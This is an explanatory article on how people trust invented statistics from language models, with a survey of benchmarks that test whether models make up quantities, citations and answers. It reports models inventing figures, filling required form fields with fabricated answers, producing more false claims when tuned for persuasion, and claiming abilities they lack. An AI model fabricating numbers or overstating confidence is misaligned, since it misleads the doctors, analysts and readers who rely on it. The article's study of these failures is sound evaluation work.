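The bixonimania hoax showed that chatbots would repeat a made-up disease, but not how many trained people would believe them. Bastien Le Guellec and colleagues at Lille University Hospital in France and elsewhere tested this in *Hallucination by proxy in LLM-assisted differential diagnosis* (2026), using another made-up disease, "neurocadmiumatosis". They asked 41 doctors to diagnose cases from brain MRI scans with help from a language model, which the researchers had instructed to name the fake disease as the most likely diagnosis.

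Eighteen of the doctors (44%) added neurocadmiumatosis to their own list of possible diagnoses, according to 山下 (2026), in *AIが生成した“存在しない病名”、研修医の44％が信用 見抜けた医師との差は？*. The headline's claim that they trusted the name is a little strong, since 15 of the 18 still ranked the correct diagnosis first and the fake one second or third. Their median confidence in the fake disease was 37%, compared with 80% for their first choice.

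Only the less experienced doctors accepted the fake disease. Of the 26 with six months or less of training in neuroradiology (reading scans of the brain and nerves), 18 accepted it. None of the 15 with more training did. If training made no difference, the chance of all 18 falling in the less experienced group would be about 1 in 130,000. But 15 people are too few to show that experienced doctors would never accept it. Even if 18% of them would, a group of 15 would include none of those doctors about one time in twenty.

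The model also raised the doctors' accuracy from 52% to 61%, and those who accepted the fake disease improved as much as those who rejected it. A doctor who judged the tool by results would therefore have had good reason to keep using it.

An experienced neuroradiologist knows most of the diseases that can show up on a brain scan, so an unfamiliar name seems suspicious. Trainees often come across real diseases they have never heard of. Nearly everyone is in the trainee's position with statistics, because no specialist knows every percentage in a field.

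Doctors also had trouble recognizing false research findings. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study in which 20 emergency and trauma doctors in Germany each read four abstracts written by GPT-5 Thinking. Half of the abstracts made false claims and gave plausible explanations for them. The doctors said they would act on true abstracts in 31 of 40 readings (78%) and on false ones in 23 of 40 (58%). Yesil concludes that they accepted false abstracts almost as often as true ones, but the gap is 20 percentage points. The sample is too small to show whether the doctors had some ability to tell the abstracts apart or the gap was due to chance.

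The doctors rated the false abstracts nearly as precise as the true ones. They gave higher precision scores to the abstracts they would act on. Precision may have persuaded them, or they may have decided to believe an abstract first and then rated it generously.

Doctors trained in the use of AI can also be misled. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. One randomly chosen group received ChatGPT suggestions with serious errors planted in them, and that group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether it helped.

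### Precise and round numbers

People tend to treat an exact number as a sign of confidence. In experiments by the psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer and colleagues, participants compared answers such as "2,611 miles" and "2,600 miles" and judged the people who gave more exact answers to be more confident. Another 163 people played a price-guessing game in which audience members suggested prices such as $60 or $63. For later rounds, the players preferred advisers who had given more precise estimates, according to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*. The players were responding to apparent confidence, which is not the same as expertise, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*.

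It is reasonable to take a precise number as a sign of accuracy when it comes from a person. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that people's more precise estimates tended to be more accurate, and that precision revealed something about their confidence that their own statements of confidence did not. The inference doesn't hold for language models, which also write decimals when they are guessing.

Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, tested when a number's precision stops affecting people's estimates. They told 112 people that a DVD drive sold for either $29.75 or $30 and asked what the shop had paid for it. Half were told that the figure was a major retailer's price. The others watched a computer program supposedly calculate the average price at three shops. The table shows how far the average guess was below the selling price.

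| Source of the price | Selling price of $30 | Selling price of $29.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | $8.20 below | $4.70 below |
| Computer program | $7.60 below | $8.10 below |

Guesses were $3.50 closer to the retailer's price when it was exact than when it was round, but exactness had no such effect when the price came from the program. Zhang and Schwarz explain this by the norms of conversation, under which listeners assume that a person has a reason for giving extra digits but do not assume this about a program.

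Precision also had no effect when the extra digit was irrelevant to the task. Other participants read that the basketball player ranked fifth in the league had a shooting percentage of either 50.2% or 50%. Those who saw the exact figure guessed 47.3% for the player ranked eighth, and those who saw the round one guessed 41.0%. For the player ranked 108th, the guesses were 27.9% and 32.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

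A chatbot's decimals may still influence people. The program in the experiment reported an average, and averages usually have decimals even when no one is trying to be exact. A chatbot answers in conversational sentences, so users may well treat it more like a person. Across five studies in *When do you trust AI?*, Kim, Giroux and Lee (2021) found that consumers responded better to AI recommendations with precise numbers, partly because they trusted them more. The size of the effect depended on how accurate the AI's information was and how good the product was. Once someone has pasted a chatbot's percentage into a report, readers see it as a human author's statement, which is the condition in which Zhang and Schwarz found that precision had an effect.

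### More claims, and more false ones

The largest experiment on how AI-generated facts persuade people concerned politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three studies with a total of 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Nineteen language models, all since superseded, tried to persuade participants on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation averaging nine minutes. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

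Each model received one of eight instructions, chosen at random, such as to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values or present many facts and much evidence. The instruction to present facts worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Across the eight instructions, each additional factual claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

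To check the claims, the researchers had GPT-4o extract 466,769 of them from the conversations. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and the team counted scores above 50 as accurate. Overall, 81% of the claims passed. But models told to present facts were often less accurate than the same models with other instructions:

| Model | Accurate claims when told to present facts | Accurate claims with other instructions |
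|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second study | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third study | 72% | 82% |

Training had a similar effect. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind most, and used it to choose the chatbot's replies. In open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. In the most persuasive combinations of model, instruction and training, conversations averaged 22.1 factual claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average condition.

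Two professional fact-checkers also rated 198 messages, and their accuracy scores correlated strongly with the model's (0.84). But all of those messages came from an earlier version of GPT-4o, so this is little evidence of the checker's reliability on the models in the table. An automatic checker may also mark down true claims that are hard to find online, and a model told to supply many facts may use more obscure ones. Some of the fall in accuracy could therefore be an artefact of the checking.

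The false claims seem to have accompanied the persuasion without causing it. When the researchers told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information, it persuaded no better than when they told it to present facts. Conditions with more false claims were also no more persuasive once the analysis adjusted for the total number of claims. The first of these tests is weak, because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The results also don't establish whether a false claim persuades as well as a true one or slightly less.

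Hackenburg and colleagues did not count statistics separately from other factual claims. Reading a report also differs from arguing with a chatbot, and conversations changed opinions 41–52% more than a 200-word message by the same model did. Still, the experiment suggests how invented figures could spread without anyone intending to deceive. A writer who asks a model for a more convincing draft may get more factual claims, and a larger share of them may be false. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than elite debaters, including four world champions.

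### References that nobody opens

A reference can make an answer seem more credible even if nobody opens it. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed Google's AI-written answers on subjects such as gun control and vaccine schedules to a representative sample of American adults (4,927 in the whole experiment). Those who saw reference links trusted the answers more and were more willing to share them than those who saw the same text without links. It made no difference whether the links were valid or were broken, invalid or invented.

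In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people ask GPT-4 ten questions each. The answers had zero, one or five citations, and some people saw citations taken at random from other participants' questions. Citations raised trust, and one raised it as much as five. Random citations also raised trust, but less than relevant ones did.

The two experiments gave different results on whether bad references are less convincing than good ones. The most likely reason is that Ding and colleagues' random links often had nothing to do with the question, which a person could see from the web address alone. Invented references usually fit the subject, so Li and Aral's result probably applies to them better.

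Ding and colleagues also recorded whether participants checked citations, which they could do by hovering over a citation to see its address. Participants checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%). Those who checked tended to trust the answer less, but the experiment cannot show whether checking lowered their trust or they checked because they already had doubts. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) compared several chatbots and found that ChatGPT users interacted with references the most, hovering over about 22% and clicking on about 12%. Users were satisfied even with systems whose references were less accurate.

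People describe themselves as more careful than this. In a survey for *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 51.6% of chatbot users said they always verify numbers, and 68.0% said they always verify factual content. These were different people doing different tasks, and "verify" may mean redoing a sum or asking whether a figure sounds right. Asked what would make them confident enough not to double-check, users most often requested sources. Supplying references may therefore make users less likely to check a chatbot's claims, even though references are meant to make checking possible.

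Several readers can still leave most of a report's references unchecked. If three colleagues each open a random tenth of the references, about 73% remain unopened. But professionals may check references more often than paid participants in an online experiment.

### Warnings and displayed uncertainty

Warnings can reduce trust, but it is less clear that they lead people to check. Li and Aral showed some participants answers with coloured highlighting, green where the model's confidence was high and orange where it was low. The highlighting reduced trust whether it was all orange or a mixture of both colours. Nobody saw an answer highlighted only in green, so the experiment does not show how people would react to one.

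Telling people that AI had produced the information also made them trust it less than identical text presented as ordinary search results. But people who trust information less do not necessarily check its source. Li and Aral found that participants who trusted AI answers more spent less time evaluating them but clicked more often. A warning might therefore make readers think longer about a percentage without opening the link beside it. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), by contrast, people who already trusted chatbots were less likely to check an answer against other sources. People who knew more about how chatbots work did not check more often, but they were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong.

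Page design may matter as much as a warning. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites research in which people engaged more with evidence when they could open it within the answer, for example from a drop-down button. Rounding can also signal uncertainty. For *Having Confidence in My Confidence Intervals* (2025), people who work with data considered how to present Wikipedia statistics that had been altered slightly to protect privacy. They thought an audience would immediately see that rounded numbers were imprecise, but that exact-looking ones would need an explanation. If a model wrote "about a third" instead of "34%", the figure could still be wrong, but readers would have less reason to think somebody had measured it.

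### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have followed professionals writing a real report with a chatbot and counted the invented figures they failed to catch. Participants in most of these studies had only minutes, worked alone and had little to lose by being wrong. Some of the officials and consultants who published false references missed them despite having more time, colleagues and reputations to protect.

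Researchers could ask a hundred policy analysts to each write a briefing within a week, using a chatbot that supplies 20 planted figures. Some figures would have no reference, some would have an invented one, and some would cite a real source that does not contain the number. The researchers would count how many of each kind remain in the first draft, after a colleague's review and in the final version, to find out which kind is most likely to remain and who catches the others. If half of the analysts also saw a warning beside each figure, the researchers could measure whether the warning led them to open the source or only made them less sure of the figure.

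Such a study would be awkward to run. Analysts who knew its purpose would check more than usual, so the researchers would have to hide that purpose until the end. They would also need the employer's consent and a reliable way to remove every planted figure before anyone outside the study read the briefing.

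## How to test whether a model invents quantities

A model's invention rate is the share of unanswerable questions that it answers with a figure. To measure it, a tester needs questions that are certain to be unanswerable. The most direct methods are to remove a value from a document and ask for it, or to ask for a statistic that nobody ever collected. Testers also repeat a question to see whether the answers agree, ask for a range instead of a single number, and trace the figures in a long report to their sources. These last three methods pick up ordinary mistakes as well as inventions, so they do not give an invention rate by themselves.

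### Removing the answer from a document

A tester who controls the document can be sure that the answer is missing. In September 2026, Earn an Honest Dollar, a marketplace where AI agents buy services from one another, ran such a test for *Calling the AI bluff*. The company wrote 42 pairs of web pages. The pages in each pair differed by one row. For example, one page gave a product's current price and the other left it out. Both contained a decoy, such as an old price ("Was $493.00") or, when the question was about the author, the name of a fact-checker.

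The company had 16 language models fill in fields from these pages and counted how often they filled in a field whose value was missing. It left out email addresses, where the decoy could pass as a fair answer, which left up to 36 missing fields per model. In one version of the task, the company told the models to enter "null" (the usual code for an empty field) for anything not on the page, and added "Do not guess." The models filled in 116 of 574 missing fields (20.2%) with this instruction and 405 of 573 (70.7%) without it. All 16 gave $493 as the current price without the instruction, and only one did with it.

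The instruction told the models "do not guess" and also said they could leave a field empty. The company appears to have removed both parts together, so the test cannot show which one helped, although the company credits "do not guess" in its headline. Without permission to leave a field empty, a model might fill it in just to finish the task.

In many of the wrong answers, the models had copied a real number from the wrong place, which is not strictly inventing a figure. Firecrawl, a paid extraction service in the same test, filled in 24 of 36 missing fields and took every answer from the decoy. Some of the fields were for names or places rather than quantities. The published table also covers only the pages with a missing value, so a program that always returned "null" would have ranked first.

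In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) varied the answer format instead of the instruction. He showed 13 models a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the text of the replies, and asked how people had reacted. The models answered in prose, in a form that allowed "insufficient evidence", or in a form that required an answer in every field. The table gives the share of responses from five of the models that made something up.

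| Model | Prose | Form allowing "insufficient evidence" | Form requiring an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |

Haiku scored 0% in the last column because it refused to fill in the form, which would crash a program that expected a completed one. When models answered in prose, an instruction not to infer people's mood cut invention from 39% to 4%. When the form required an answer, the same instruction made no difference for four of six models, though Usman ran only ten trials per model. This fits the marketplace's result if "do not guess" works mainly when the model is also allowed to leave an answer out.

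Usman's fields asked for moods, themes and quotations, not numbers. In a second test, on untranscribed customer calls, GPT-5.5 invented the customer's mood in all 20 cases but never invented a quotation. The mood field accepted only words from a fixed list, while the quotation field allowed "no quote available". A field that accepts only a number makes it just as hard to report missing information as the mood field did, so requiring a percentage is probably risky too.

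*Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (2026) tested models on questions about investments and gave them a lookup tool. When the tool returned a figure for the wrong quantity, three models answered wrongly 96 times out of 126. With properly labelled data, they answered wrongly 7 times. The labelled data also contained the right figure, so clearer labels alone may not explain the improvement.

Removing a value tests only reading, usually of a short page, and this is the method's main weakness. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) extends the method to long documents by hiding the relevant pages or corrupting the numbers on them. But if the document is real, a model may remember the deleted value from training, and a correct answer would then count as an invention. Made-up pages avoid this problem but may be easier or harder than real ones.

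### Asking for statistics that nobody collected

To test a model's memory or its research, a tester needs to ask for a figure that does not exist anywhere. *DeepWeb-Bench* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) included such questions in 100 research tasks. Each task was a table with eight questions about each of eight companies or other subjects. Nine models could search the web and open documents for up to 30 minutes per task. When no authoritative source gave the figure, a model earned full marks for explaining that it was not available, half marks for giving a wide range and a method for reaching it, and no marks for giving a precise number.

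One question was about a quantity that the company does not disclose. Claude Opus 4.7 replied that the figure was not available, and DeepSeek V4 Flash gave a range. Qwen 3.6 Plus gave a precise number and cited an anonymous blog. Qwen failed the question, but it may not have invented the number, since the blogger could have made it up.

Two people then sorted 500 failed answers by cause. "Hallucinated precision", which means giving a precise value when the true answer was unavailable or only a range, accounted for 22% of the failures of the four best models and 38% of those of the other five. These percentages are shares of failures. An invention rate would instead divide the number of made-up figures by the number of questions with no available answer.

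It is hard to prove that nobody collected a statistic, as the researchers who investigated the 80% biodiversity claim found. It is easier to confirm that a subject is made up. *The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)* (2025) used nonexistent experts and concepts generated by GPT-5.1, such as a professor at a "Zurich Institute for Theoretical Biology", and the researchers searched Google Scholar to confirm that each was fictional. But a model may respond with doubt because the name is unfamiliar, which would not show how it handles a question about a real town whose unemployment rate nobody measured.

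Another way to test a model is to leave out a value that a calculation needs. JurisTech's *2026 LLM Hallucination Benchmark Research Note* (2026) reports a software vendor's test of this kind, in which the weakest models made up the missing values and calculated from them. Telling the models to be truthful raised GPT-5.4's rating from "fair" to "very good", but GPT-5.5's fell from "very good" to "good".

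### Asking the same question repeatedly

A model that is guessing will often give a different number each time. Semantic entropy, a measure that Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, turns this into a score. The tester asks a question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and calculates

H = −Σ p × ln p

where p is the share of answers in each group. If all ten answers agree, H is 0. If they split evenly between two figures, it is 0.69, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30.

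Grouping answers by meaning matters because "34%" and "about a third" are nearly the same answer, while "34%" and "43%" are not, although they look more alike. The tester must also decide how close two numbers have to be to count as the same answer. The three Copilot totals in *Weber* would count as one answer if rounded to the nearest $10,000 and as three if compared to the dollar.

High entropy is a useful warning, but low entropy does not show that a figure has a source. A model that gives one invented number a probability of 95%, perhaps because that number is common in similar sentences, will repeat it in all ten answers about 60% of the time. If the tester sets the model to always choose the most likely next fragment, the answers will almost always agree, even if the figure is invented. This is consistent with Wang's finding that many answers were wrong even when all the repeats matched.

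Answers can also agree because they rely on the same misleading document. In *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, all nine answers to one question cited 7.6% as evidence that a category of investment funds had beaten a stock index. The tool had supplied that figure, but the figure measured something else.

Comparing a model's answers to different questions can expose invented figures that repeating the same question misses. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) trained a small model on financial material and had it summarise 240 texts. The sum "USD 1011 million" appeared in half of the summaries, whatever the text was about. Ten summaries of one text would have looked reassuringly consistent, but a reader comparing summaries of ten different texts would have found the same sum in about five of them.

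### Asking for a range

A tester can also ask the model for a range that has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Over many questions, about 90% of the ranges should contain it, but far fewer did in the tests below.

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models to forecast 1,000 quantities reported in the news, such as the shortfall in the world's silver supply. The models could search about 320,000 earlier articles. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) asked for rough estimates, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. *CausalDS* (2026) asked models to estimate the size of effects from data.

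| Test | Confidence requested | Ranges that contained the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Qin and Andriushchenko | 90% | 61.5% to 79.1%, depending on the model |
| Epstein and colleagues | 99% | 65% on average |
| *CausalDS* | 95% | 39% overall, 46% for GPT-6 Astra |

Asking for a higher confidence level did not necessarily produce ranges that contained the answer more often. When Epstein and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for 90%, 95% and 99% confidence ranges, 63%, 59% and 64% of them, respectively, contained the answer. In Qin and Andriushchenko's test, the models did worse with large quantities. For most models, more than 80% of ranges contained the answer when it was between 1 and 10, but less than 65% did when it was above 100,000.

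A model could pass such a test by giving uselessly wide ranges, so researchers also penalise width. For a 90% range, the usual score is the width of the range, plus 20 times the distance to the true value if that value falls outside it. Lower scores are better. If a town's unemployment rate is 4.5%, the range 4–6% scores 2. The narrower range 4.8–5.2% misses by 0.3 points and scores 0.4 + 20 × 0.3 = 6.4. The range 0–100% contains the true value but scores 100.

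A model can give a wide range that still misses the true value. *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested eight models on predicting how well algorithms would perform. Their ranges were 8 to 27 times wider than the true confidence intervals, yet the ranges from seven of the eight models did worse than ranges chosen at random.

Epstein and colleagues corrected the overconfidence without changing the model. They measured how far the true values fell outside its ranges on one set of questions, then widened its ranges on new questions to match. The widened 99% ranges contained the true value about 99% of the time, but the method works only if the new questions resemble the old ones.

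The main limitation of these tests is that every question has a true answer. The results show that models underestimate how wrong they may be, which helps to explain why they give needlessly exact figures. But the tests do not show how often a model would give a range for something that nobody has measured, and a tester would have no true answer to score such a range against.

### Tracing every figure in a report

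Chatbots with research tools can produce reports containing hundreds of figures. To check a report thoroughly, a tester lists every figure, opens the page cited for it and records whether the number is there and means what the report says it means. The tester also redoes the calculations and marks the figures that have no citation. At five minutes each, 200 figures would take almost 17 hours.

That is probably why research tests seldom go this far. The closest results come from Xie and colleagues, who graded each answer together with its derivation. Failure to locate a source caused only 12–14% of the errors they examined. Among the four best models, the most common fault was combining figures incorrectly, at 31%.

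For example, GPT-5.5 had to work out the Chinese carmaker BYD's gross profit per vehicle. It found the right profit margin (20.2%) and number of vehicles (4.27 million), but applied the margin to the whole company's revenue of 777 billion yuan instead of the car division's 602 billion. A tester who only looked up these inputs would have found them all in good sources. Xie and colleagues write that the result was 34% too low, but by their own figures it should have been about 29% too high, because the model used the larger revenue.

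A language model can do some of the checking. *Earn an Honest Dollar* had GPT-6 Luna judge whether a page supported each value that the extraction services had returned. The model rejected 38 of the 49 made-up values and none of the 47 correct ones, for about half a cent in total. A second checker, Jev 1.13, missed all six cases in which a recipe's resting, cooking or total time was given as its preparation time. Each page was short and had one value to check, so a long report would probably be harder.

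The grader also needs a clear rule for figures that are not in the reference answer. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a test on American company filings, classes any number absent from the evidence as fabricated. But under its instructions, information is not a hallucination if it is merely missing from the reference answer. A grader who followed the second rule could accept an invented percentage.

A number can appear on the cited page and still be misreported. According to *pre ingestion an overlooked source of rag hallucinations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, retrieval systems that split documents into pieces can separate a number from a qualifier such as "projected". The resulting report then presents a forecast as a measurement and cites a page that contains the number. Tracing a number to the cited page also doesn't check whether the page itself is correct, so any figure copied correctly from StateGlobe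 would have passed.

### Figures that nobody asked for

People often ask a model for a summary or a draft, and the model adds numbers without being asked. Li and Liu tested this with Mistral-7B, a small open model. They trained one version on 1,000 samples of financial writing, another on 3,500, and a third on 3,500 samples that also included financial questions and calculation exercises. The original model and the three trained versions each summarised 240 texts, a third of them excerpts from real company filings. Half the texts contained no absolute amounts, such as sums of money.

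Li and Liu sorted unsupported quantities into three levels by how hard they are to detect:

- Overt inventions are sums with a currency, such as "USD 1.3 billion". A program can find them by searching for currency signs next to numbers.
- Covert-explicit inventions are amounts without a currency, such as "3.3 billion". A program has to extract each one and compare it with the source.
- Covert-implicit inventions are claims that imply a quantity, such as "maintained stable debt levels". Detecting them requires an understanding of the sentence. Unsupported percentages also count here.

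The table gives the share of summaries that the detection program flagged at each level.

| Version | Overt | Covert-explicit | Covert-implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.4% | 3.3% | 17.9% |
| 1,000 samples of financial writing | 82.5% | 34.6% | 3.8% |
| 3,500 samples of financial writing | 64.6% | 16.2% | 9.6% |
| 3,500 samples with questions and calculations | 90.8% | 45.8% | 13.3% |

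The rise from 5.4% to between 64.6% and 90.8% therefore covers only amounts with a currency. The paper's abstract gives 98% for the last version, which does not match its results. Most of the 5.4% is false alarms. Li and Liu explain that the program flagged dollar amounts the original model had correctly copied from real filings. The covert-implicit column is even less reliable, because the program also flagged accurate paraphrases such as "remained stable".

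The clearest comparison uses the 120 texts with no absolute amounts. The program flagged an overt invention in one of the original model's summaries and in 116 of those by the version trained on 1,000 samples. For a text that gave a 142% rise in data-centre revenue but no sums of money, that version's summary reported revenue of USD 1.3 billion and growth of 13%.

Li and Liu conclude that training on calculations makes invention worse, but their evidence is mixed. On the texts without amounts, the version trained on calculations invented sums in 108 summaries, slightly fewer than the 116. It did worse only on texts that already contained amounts. The comparison with the other version trained on 3,500 samples is also unfair, because that version often repeated one sentence until it ran out of space, which left it less room to invent anything.

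The experiment used one small, outdated model, so its rates do not apply to commercial chatbots. But it does show that a company can teach a model to invent sums by training it on professional documents full of them. In a separate test, training on calculations alone raised the share of nearly correct answers to financial problems from 0% to 32%. A model can therefore get better at arithmetic without learning when to leave a number out.

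### A protocol with 200 questions

A tester could write 100 questions that have no available answer and 100 matching questions that do. Suppose a statistical office has published unemployment rates for towns since 2010. A question about one town's rate in 2014 has an answer, but the same question about 2006 does not, unless someone else measured it. The tester should ask the office about the 2006 rate, search for other estimates, and discard the pair if a figure turns up.

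The answerable questions are there to catch a model that always abstains. *RxScribe Bench* (2026) applies the same reasoning to handwritten Indian medical prescriptions. Leaving illegible fields blank shows care only if the model fills in the legible ones. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) uses two versions of each multiple-choice question about Arctic science, one with the correct option removed.

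A simple score is the number of answerable questions the model answers minus the number of unanswerable questions it answers. On a test with 100 questions of each kind, a model that always abstains scores 0, and so does one that always gives a figure. A model that answers 90 of the answerable questions and invents figures for 30 of the unanswerable ones scores 60. The tester should report separately how many of the 90 answers were right.

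Each response also needs a label. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reproduces a common set of grading instructions, under which a language model labels each response only as an abstention or not. For statistics, a third label would be useful for openly stated estimates, such as "probably 4–6%, judging by the national rate", because these are not invented figures. A model can do most of the labelling if people check a sample. In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026), GPT-6 Luna's labels for whether a response contained an answer matched people's labels in all 40 ordinary cases and in 19 of 20 deliberately difficult ones.

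#### How much 100 questions can show

With only 100 unanswerable questions, the result is approximate. A standard way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of questions, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If a model invents 30 figures in 100 questions, the interval runs from 21.9% to 39.6%. If another model invents 20, its interval runs from 13.3% to 28.9%. The two intervals overlap, so the first model may not be worse. Asking each of the 100 questions three times does not give the precision of 300 different questions, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes.

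A model that scores zero may still invent quantities. If its true invention rate were 3%, it would get through 100 questions without inventing any about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The Wilson interval, which allows for error in both directions, puts the upper limit at 3.7%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), would wrongly give a range of 0% to 0%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that formula unreliable, especially in small tests. In *Template-as-Ontology* (2026), a system that could choose only from a fixed list fabricated nothing in 72 trials, for which the upper limit is 5.07%.

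#### Search on and off

The tester should put all 200 questions to the model twice, once with web search and once without. Without search, the model can't copy a figure from a page during the test, although it may have learned the figure from a false page in training. With search, the tester saves every page the model opens. If the figure is on one of them, the model repeated it, as Qwen did with the anonymous blog. If it is on none of them, the model either invented it or recalled it from training.

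Search may make a model more willing to give a figure, even if the pages it finds are wrong. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026), 12 models made decisions based on market data. They committed to a prediction in 37.6% of cases when they saw real indicators, in 36.8% when every indicator was false and in 24.5% when they saw none. For the three Claude models, the share rose from 1.4% without indicators to 40.3% with false ones.

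Models may miss an implausible statistic during a search even if they can recognise it when they see it alone. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) showed models a 95% confidence interval of 74.97–75.03% for a survey of 2,400 accounts. The correct interval would be almost 60 times as wide. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the figure "mathematically implausible" when it saw the claim alone, but when models had to combine several sources, they described the same interval in terms such as "statistically robust".

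A tester could add a few pages with false figures and see how often the model repeats those figures. The pages should go into a saved collection that only the tested model can search, like the fixed set of articles that Qin and Andriushchenko used. Publishing them on the open web would create another public source of false figures like StateGlobe.

#### Ordinary writing tasks

Asking a model directly for a statistic may make it more careful than it is in normal use. The tester should therefore also request ordinary documents on the same 100 unanswerable topics, such as a newsletter article about the town's job market in 2006, without mentioning accuracy. The tester then looks for a source for every figure in the drafts and reports how many drafts contain at least one invented figure.

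The format of the conversation can change the result. *Protective Capacity Hallucination* (2026) tested whether models claim abilities they lack. Claude did so in 10% of sessions written as a monologue and in 97% of those written as a dialogue. The false claims were not about numbers, but a difference this large is a good reason to test more than one format. If a company plans to use a model to fill in forms, the test should also include a form with required number fields.

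Running each of the 200 questions and 100 writing tasks once with search on and once with it off produces 600 responses per model. Tracing the figures in the drafts to their sources would take most of the time.

### Results for recent models

Recent tests cover several of these skills separately. Some of the models tested already have successors. The table shows which tests involve numbers.

| Test | Result | Numbers? |
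|---|---|---|
| Earn an Honest Dollar, September 2026 | With the instruction, Gemini 3.8 Flash filled in 1 of 36 missing fields, GPT-6 Luna and Sonnet 5 filled in 5, and Solar Pro 4 filled in 19 | Some fields |
| *CausalDS* | 46% of GPT-6 Astra's 95% ranges contained the true value | Yes |
| Xie and colleagues | GPT-5.5 scored 33.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 31.8% on research tasks | Yes |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | 79.1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 90% ranges contained the true value | Yes |
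| Usman | GPT-5.5 made up an answer in 2% of prose responses and in every form that required one | No |

The marketplace's test is the only one here that counts how often models supply a number missing from the source. The models were reading short pages, so the error rates are weak evidence of how often models invent statistics when they recall them from training or do research. The ranking is also imprecise, because Gemini 3.8 Flash's one error in 36 is compatible with a true rate from 0.5% to 14.2%.

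Other recent tests compare a model's stated confidence with its accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) examined answers that models gave with at least 90% confidence. GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence in those answers averaged about 98%, but only 81–83% of them were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged about 94% confidence, and 89–95% of those answers were right.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.103, about the same as the one person tested (0.105). The older Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.251, no better than the 0.25 a model would get by always saying 50%.

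*We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) describes a test of 544 prompts that Google introduced in November 2026. It measures how often models get easy questions right every time. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the best model, from one of Google's competitors, scored 92.4%. If that is the share of prompts the model always got right, it failed at least once on about 41 of them. But all the questions have answers, so a model could score 100% and still invent a figure whenever there is none to find.

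## Rules for models and publishers on producing numbers

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents on how they want their models to behave, and both ask the models to be honest about uncertainty. OpenAI has also given its models a rule for writing numbers. Courts, journals and newsrooms have rules for people who publish a model's figures, but so far they have mostly punished people for invented references.

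### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told models to round uncertain quantities, to use words such as "about" or "around" with them and, when appropriate, to give a range. If a user asks how many species of large animals died out in the last ice age, "over 100" and "100-150" are good answers, and "127" is a bad one.

OpenAI has changed the Spec at least twice since then. In August 2026 it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). The question "Why do 34% of bicycle thefts happen at railway stations?" has an unsupported premise if nobody has counted. In October the company reorganised the document around five values, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of these, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful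 about what the model is unsure of, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI also retired most of its detailed style guidance, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them "philosophically and practically similar". The October 2025 version is therefore still a fair guide to OpenAI's approach, though individual rules and examples may have changed.

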